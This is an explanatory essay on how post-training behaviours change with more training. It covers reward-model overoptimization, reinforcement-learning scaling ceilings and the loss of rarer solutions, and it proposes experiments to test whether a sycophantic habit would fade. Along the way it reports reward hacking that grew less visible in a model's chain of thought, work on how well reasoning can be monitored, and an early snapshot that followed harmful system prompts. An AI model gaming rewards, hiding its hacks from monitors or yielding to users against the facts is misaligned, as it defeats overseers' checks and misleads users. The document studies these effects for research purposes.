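A reward is easiest to game when it is itself a model's prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is fairly accurate on ordinary answers. As the language model shifts towards unusual answers, it produces some that the reward model overrates, and training reinforces them. The measured reward keeps climbing, but the true quality of the answers rises and then falls.

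Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this curve in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout every run would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts and supplied the reward for training. With reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

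R = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current model and the one at the start, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and disappears at e times (about 2.7 times) that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the gain reaches 1.8 at a distance of 4.5 and is back to zero at 12.2. Any further and the model is worse than before reinforcement learning began. Larger reward models, and more data to train them on, gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early.

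Early stopping preserves the good answers at the peak, which are transient. More of the same training would replace them with answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Much of today's reinforcement learning replaces the learned reward with a check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. A check is harder to fool, but long runs can still go wrong. EvoLM reports that accuracy dropped sharply in runs on 350,000 or 400,000 questions, even though only correct answers were rewarded. Late in those runs, answers became so long that they often overran the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. This looks more like instability than gaming of the check, since an answer that is cut off presumably earns nothing. Training for up to 32 passes over 100,000 questions caused no such collapse.

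Reward hacking also persists. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that was not part of any product. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common over that run.

### How close do reinforcement learning runs get to a ceiling?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They found that a model's pass rate on held-out maths problems follows an S-shaped curve:

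R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value the team fitted for their own recipe in one comparison, a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

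The largest run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, which is good evidence that the pass rate was approaching a ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while three repeats of a single recipe differed by only about 0.02. A model that has converged under one recipe may therefore still improve a lot under another.

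The curve also covers only the pass rate on held-out problems. When the team used small batches of questions, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while that pass rate was still rising. The data changed as the model improved, because the final recipe dropped any question once the model got it right 90% of the time.

Most researchers lack the computing power to train until the curve flattens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* deliberately studies only the rising part, since reaching the plateau in every run would have taken far more computing, and the shorter runs gave only a weak estimate of the ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also place the plateau far beyond the reach of most runs with a limited budget. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted two curves to its scores, Khatri's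 formula and one that has no ceiling and rises by the same amount with every doubling of computing. Up to step 200, the two were often nearly indistinguishable.

The team then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the run with 5,000 coding problems added levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths and much less so for coding and planning. The early part of a run may therefore not be enough to tell how far away the ceiling is, especially for skills outside the training data. This is compatible with Khatri's results, which come from longer runs and from test questions of the same kind as the training questions.

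Published figures suggest that developers have also stopped post-training well before their models finished improving. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Olmo 3 provides more direct evidence, because 21 more days of the same training on the same model raised its instruction-following score by 20 points.

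### Rarer solutions disappear

The range of problems a model can solve may shrink while its accuracy rises towards its ceiling. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 25.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

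EvoLM reports a similar pattern with up to 32 passes of reinforcement learning over 100,000 questions. Accuracy on a single attempt peaked at around 8 to 16 passes, though the paper's summary says it levelled off at 4 to 8. Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell substantially after only 4 passes. Among problems the model could solve at all, the share of correct attempts kept rising, so training was making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

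*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in a larger model. It followed an 8-billion-weight Llama model through Ai2's Tülu 3.1 recipe (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers). After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its starting point at pass@16 on a set of competition maths problems. At pass@256 it scored lower than both its starting point and checkpoints from earlier in the stage. The ability to solve more problems given many attempts was therefore temporary, and a developer who valued it would have stopped training sooner.

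The same study measured how the model's internal states changed. Its main measure is the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% lies along one of them and 1% along each of the others, it is about 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO steadily raised the effective rank, and reinforcement learning steadily lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that the first two stages make room for particular examples and preferences, while reinforcement learning concentrates the model on whatever earns reward. It would be too much to conclude that reinforcement learning undid the earlier stages, because the measure counts directions without identifying them. The team describe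 their findings as mainly correlational.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before reinforcement learning and 16 after, and grouped them by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about 13% of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier ones. Some of these strategies may have been rare before training rather than new.

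The range also doesn't always shrink. On a planning puzzle that the original model almost never solved, training on maths raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%, and raised the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) from 34% to 51%. Training can eliminate a rare but useful strategy, but it can also make that strategy common.

Their mathematical model suggests that whether a rare strategy survives training may depend on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model starts out answering a question with one sound strategy 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and unsound strategies the rest of the time. With even a tiny penalty, long training on that question eliminates the unsound strategies but keeps the two sound ones in their original ratio, so they end at 75% and 25%, and the rarer one is an equilibrium behaviour. With no penalty, the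 more common strategy takes over completely, so the rarer one is transient. This matters in practice because Khatri's team used no such penalty, and neither did several large runs described in published reports. However, the result assumes a fixed list of strategies and a much simpler network than a language model.

### Snapshots that developers tested before release

Developers often test several versions of a model during post-training, and their system cards (the safety reports published with a model) sometimes mention behaviour that is missing from the released version. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that early snapshots readily followed harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives the model), even when these involved planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic traced part of the problem to a fine-tuning data set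 it had accidentally left out. After Anthropic changed the training, the model complied much less often.

A deliberate change removed this behaviour, so its disappearance is not evidence that it was transient. We don't know whether more of the original training would also have removed it. System cards probably contain few cases that would settle such questions, because a developer who finds a serious fault in a snapshot has little reason to wait and see whether it fades.

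The small Gemini run comes closer to the definition. Its training put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in that reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The evidence is limited to a short passage about a small experiment, and nobody knows whether the model would also have mentioned hacking less often if the second run had been longer.

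### Will models keep reasoning in the open?

Developers rely on the chain of thought to notice misbehaviour, so they want to know whether more training will make it less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures. One is how capable a model is without written reasoning, since a model that can do a task without it leaves less for a monitor to read. The other is controllability, how well a model can control what its written reasoning shows. Jeffrey Wang and his colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. They call the two measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

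An OpenAI study from March 2026 suggests the opposite about reinforcement learning. In two families of open models, controllability rose with model size but fell quickly with more post-training. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the model or on what the training rewards, but then nobody can assume which way further post-training will change a given model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which might help explain such differences.

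Developers can also try to restore properties that training has weakened. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. As with Claude Opus 4, this was a deliberate change, so it shows that the damage was reversible, but not that more of the same training would have reversed it.

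Wang's team found that models with lower perplexity before post-training reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. If the relationship also holds within a single training run, stopping pre-training later would reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. A correlation across models cannot establish that, because the models may also differ in size and design.

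## How can one test whether a behaviour would survive more training?

Researchers need experiments to find out what longer training would do to a model, and biologists' tests of traits suggest several. Researchers can continue a run, disturb the behaviour and resume training, compare the behaviour with its rival, replay the run from saved checkpoints, or train a small model for far longer than usual. Few studies were designed to answer this question, but several come close to one of these tests.

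### An invented case: a model that gives in

Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and has plenty of similar text left. When the model answers a factual question correctly and the user then insists on a wrong answer, the model gives in 50% of the time. When the user makes a neutral remark instead, the model still drops its correct answer 20% of the time. The behaviour to test is the 30-percentage-point difference.

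The neutral remark matters because models often drop answers without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* used such a control on moral questions, after writing the model's first verdict into the conversation. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pre-training stage, the model abandoned that verdict with an average probability of 46% after a neutral remark and 70% after an opposing opinion, so the opinion itself accounted for only 24 percentage points.

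Even with this control, the rate of changed answers can mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that it reflects both how strongly a user's claim pulls the model and how firmly the model held its answer. A model that learns more facts may change its answers less often even if the pull is as strong as before. The developer can limit this problem by comparing questions that the model answers with similar confidence at every checkpoint.

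The developer also has to choose one behaviour and one stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, on three families of open models. Supervised fine-tuning made Olmo 3 7B abandon correct answers less often (61%, down from 78%) but agree with users' opinions more often (80%, up from 72%). In every comparison, the score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Continuing only the preference training of a released assistant could therefore test the wrong stage. The invented case avoids this problem by staying within pre-training.

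### Continue the run

The simplest test is to resume training on fresh text from the same mixture. The developer has to restore the weights and the optimiser state, which is the record of recent gradients that the training software uses to work out each update. Ai2 did something similar when it continued Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for 21 days, although its aim was to improve the model.

The extra training has to be long. Suppose the 30-point effect halves with every doubling of the data. Adding 100 billion tokens to the first 2 trillion increases the data by only 5% and lowers the effect by 1.4 points. With 1,000 questions, the random error is about two points, so the developer would probably miss the drop. The effect would fall to 15 points at 4 trillion tokens and to 7.5 at 8 trillion. The right measure is therefore the change per doubling of the data.

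There may not be enough fresh text to double a model's training. The first stage of Olmo 3 32B ended 0.43 trillion tokens short of a full pass through its data, so the unused text would extend that stage by only 8%. Doubling it would require repeating text or using a new data mixture, and either could change the result.

The learning rate is the main confound. If the run resumes at the low rate it ended on, the weights barely move, and the behaviour would probably persist whether or not training favours it. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks first trained on corrupted data recovered better when training restarted at the initial learning rate than at a lower one.

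Raising the learning rate causes a different problem, because disturbing the model may be enough to remove the behaviour. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) measured this disturbance by raising the rate and continuing training on the same dataset. Held-out loss rose by up to 0.1, or up to 0.2 when the peak rate was twice as high, and the models recovered slowly. For comparison, Chinchilla's estimated distance from convergence is about 0.075 by the 2024 constants. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) found the same effect and suggests that a model may leave a minimum as the rate rises, then move back towards it as the rate falls. A behaviour that vanished at the peak rate might therefore return, so the developer should measure it only after lowering the rate again.

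Returning to a checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay is better, because the rate then never has to be raised. The developer makes two copies of the checkpoint. One goes through the decay immediately. The other trains at the high rate until the amount of data has doubled, then goes through the same decay. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) used branches of this kind with a model of 100 million weights, and found that loss before decay reliably predicted which run would be best afterwards. Behaviours may be less predictable than loss, so both copies need the decay before their behaviour is compared. The timing of the decay also matters, since Wen and colleagues found that starting it just after a sudden jump in loss left a small model's final loss 0.02 higher.

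### Disturb the behaviour and resume

If training maintains a behaviour, more of the same training should restore that behaviour after a disturbance. In the invented case, the developer briefly fine-tunes one copy of the model to stand its ground, which cuts the effect from 30 points to 5, and another to give in more often, which raises it to 50. A third copy, the control, is fine-tuned for just as long on something unrelated. All three then resume the original pre-training. An effect that was still growing would also recover from 5 points, but only an effect at equilibrium should return to about 30 from both 5 and 50 and stay there.

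A memory simulation in *What should we forget?* (2025) illustrates why the control matters. Deleting a third of the entries in a memory store reduced accuracy on them from 94.7% to 50.2%, no better than chance. Accuracy recovered to 93.9% when the deleted patterns kept recurring in new experience, but it did not recover when they never recurred, while an undamaged copy of the store still had them.

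A behaviour can persist simply because nothing removes it. Such a behaviour is better called *leftover* than transient or equilibrium, because further training doesn't remove it and wouldn't restore it if it were lost.

The closest experiment on a language model is in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). In BERT models, some attention heads learn to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure normally forms abruptly, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The researchers suppressed it with a penalty, then lifted the penalty at different points, with three random seeds for each. After brief suppression, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than usual, but after long suppression it never formed abruptly, apparently because the models had learned another strategy, which first appeared at about step 6,000.

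A behaviour's failure to return may therefore reflect what the model learned while the behaviour was missing, so the disturbance should be short. Chen and colleagues also found that lifting the penalty midway through the switch to the other strategy produced the worst models. Their experiment prevented a structure from forming rather than removing an established one. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) comes closer to testing removal. It removed the half of a model's neurons most strongly associated with a concept, retrained the model, and saved a checkpoint every three epochs to trace the concept's return.

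Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. They conclude that models tend to return towards their pre-training behaviour. However, they used unsafe examples to cause this return, so the experiment doesn't show whether more training on the original pre-training text would have the same effect.

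A quick return can also mean that the removal was incomplete. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models whose behaviour had gone back to its original level after fine-tuning in the opposite direction. These models still assigned a higher probability to the examples from their earlier fine-tuning than the original model did. In the invented case, the developer could check for such traces by also training from a checkpoint saved before the model began giving in. If the effect grows to about 30 points from that checkpoint too, hidden traces cannot be the explanation.

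### Compare the behaviour with its rival

The training text determines whether giving in or standing firm has the lower loss. Suppose that when someone in the text insists on a mistake, the next speaker gives in 25% of the time, and that the first word of the reply determines whether they do. On that word, a model that gives in 50% of the time has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a model that matches the text. Training therefore pushes the rate down towards 25%, close to the 20% that follows a neutral remark. If speakers in the text give in half the time, the model already matches them, and this part of the loss doesn't reduce the habit.

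The developer has to measure the loss on these exchanges separately. If one occurs every 100,000 tokens, matching the text lowers the average loss by about 1.3 millionths per token, which is too little to notice.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, predicted whether a network would end up memorising or using a general rule in grokking by comparing the size of the weights each strategy needs. Weight decay favours the strategy that produces confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general rule does not. Below some critical number of examples, the network should therefore end up memorising, even if it has already learned the rule.

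To test this, the team took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on fewer examples. Their accuracy on new examples collapsed. Near the critical number of examples, one network ended up using a mixture of both strategies, with 83% accuracy. The networks lost the rule after the data changed, so the rule was not transient in the strict sense, but the comparison correctly predicted the direction of change.

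In artificial tasks, researchers can define both competing strategies exactly. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each strategy as a formula and scored every checkpoint from 0 to 1 by which formula its predictions matched better. Giving in to users has no such formula. It may also share parts with useful habits, such as continuing a conversation in the same tone. If so, measuring the loss only on arguments about facts would leave out benefits elsewhere that help maintain the behaviour.

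### Repeat from other checkpoints and seeds

The result of a single continued training run may be a fluke. The developer could resume training from checkpoints at 1, 1.5 and 2 trillion tokens, using three different data orders for each. If the effect fades in all nine runs, chance is unlikely to be the reason. If it fades only in runs from the later checkpoints, something the model learned after the earlier ones may have made the change possible.

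*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) ran a small version of this check. In its results, there were signs that one way of training a small model might overtake another with enough training. The paper therefore repeated training from the nearest checkpoint before the decay, with three random seeds. Given the uncertainty about noise, the evidence was too weak to support a strong claim.

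Naomi Saphra describes a related check in her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, which she co-wrote, found that fine-tuned models fell into separate clusters. One cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other, and the slower runs would then have caught up with more training. The team looked at several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some other models did move to the better cluster.

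Copies trained from the same checkpoint share the same starting weights and earlier training, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a run with different starting weights would behave. Outsiders can rarely test such runs. Saphra says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer than access to intermediate checkpoints.

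### Train a small model for much longer

Small models can show what happens when training continues far beyond the point where large ones stop. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) counted training tokens for 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per weight for models with under 1 billion weights and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Reaching 6,800 tokens per weight takes 3.4 trillion tokens for a model with 500 million weights, but 476 trillion tokens and about 20,000 times as much computing for one with 70 billion.

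Training for very long by repeating a small data set can cause overfitting. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights was still improving after 480 passes over 1 billion tokens. In other runs, of up to 1,000 passes, models eventually overfitted, sooner if they were larger and later if they had more distinct text. Training on fresh text is therefore a better way to test what continuing the original training would do.

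Model size itself affects whether a behaviour survives more training. Small Pythia models lost a pronoun rule that larger ones kept, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments wider networks lost the general strategy more readily. Tests on small models can therefore overstate or understate how well a behaviour would survive in a larger one, so the developer should test several sizes to see whether the time at which the behaviour fades changes predictably with size.

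### Reading the results together

This table gives the results to expect in the invented case, where the effect starts at 30 points.

| Test | Transient | Equilibrium | Fluctuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to 4 and then 8 trillion tokens | Falls to 15, then 7.5 | Stays near 30 | Swings between 5 and 55 |
| Cut the effect to 5 points and resume | Stays low, or recovers briefly and then fades | Returns to about 30 | The swings resume |
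| Raise the effect to 50 points and resume | Falls past 30 and keeps falling | Falls to about 30 and stops | The swings resume |
| Compare the loss with that of standing firm | Standing firm more often has a lower loss | The present rate has the lowest loss | Nearly equal, or the better one varies with the text |
| Repeat from other checkpoints and seeds | Fades in most runs | Settles near 30 in most runs | Switches at different times in each run |
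| Train small models for much longer | Fades | Levels off | Keeps switching |

Real results may be mixed. If an effect falls from 30 points to 12 and stays there, part of it was transient and part is at equilibrium. If an effect stays near 30 in the control but doesn't recover after being reduced to 5, it is probably a leftover.

The average can also stay steady while individual answers change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* found such shifts between questions in most models during pre-training. A developer who measured only the average might report an equilibrium and miss the fluctuation on individual questions.

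### How far does the comparison with evolution go?

In The Gradient, Saphra argues that researchers should adopt biologists' interest in history as well as their tests. She writes that for centuries Europeans thought a nesting bird was honoured to receive a cuckoo's egg, when the cuckoo was exploiting it. She warns that explanations based only on a finished model can be "just-so stories", which give a trait a purpose without accounting for how it arose. The trait may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. She recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

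Her example in Quanta Magazine, which Biderman and colleagues also use, is neurons that respond to a single class. The evidence that they harm performance is mixed. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised this selectivity during training, which raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 made no difference, and almost eliminating it lowered accuracy by about 2%.

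*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a larger network over 90 epochs of training. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few. Strongly suppressing it from the start impaired the network for as long as the suppression lasted, but suppression that began an epoch later did little harm. The neurons were therefore useful at first and mostly unnecessary afterwards, which fits the word "vestigial". They never disappeared completely, though, so more training will not necessarily erase a vestigial structure.

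Saphra acknowledges that training is not literally evolution, and some of the differences affect the tests. Selection acts on a population of coexisting variants, while training changes a single model. A rate of 50% is therefore a probability in that model's output, not the share of individuals with a trait. The test for an evolutionarily stable strategy does not carry over directly either, because a single model has no rare individuals trying an alternative.

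Training also differs from evolution in how new variants arise. Mutations are random, and a useful one may take tens of thousands of generations to appear, as it did in Lenski's bacteria. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once in a direction that lowers the loss, so it can find small improvements much sooner. But it moves only to nearby settings, so a behaviour may survive every test even though there is a better alternative that the run cannot reach.

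Developers also change the data and the objective between stages, so an equilibrium in pre-training may no longer be one as soon as fine-tuning begins. And like Lenski's bacteria, a language model may keep changing for as long as anyone trains it.

Engineers can repeat training more exactly than biologists can repeat evolution, because a revived sample of bacteria acquires different mutations each time it evolves. An engineer who has saved the weights, optimiser state, data order and random seeds can replay a stretch of training almost exactly, then replay it again with a single change. Small differences in how chips round numbers can still make replays diverge, so the engineer should also run an unchanged replay for comparison.

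Suppose the effect in the invented case stays near 30 points up to 8 trillion tokens and returns to 30 from above and below in several runs. The developer can then claim that training a model of this size on this text maintains the habit, at least between 2 and 8 trillion tokens. The developer can also predict that the next model trained the same way will give in about as often, which is a reason to change the text or the objective instead of waiting for the habit to fade. Training favours giving in only in a limited sense, because the habit may be a side effect of something else that lowers the loss. Post-training could still remove the habit, or it could be a long transient that ends at 20 trillion tokens.
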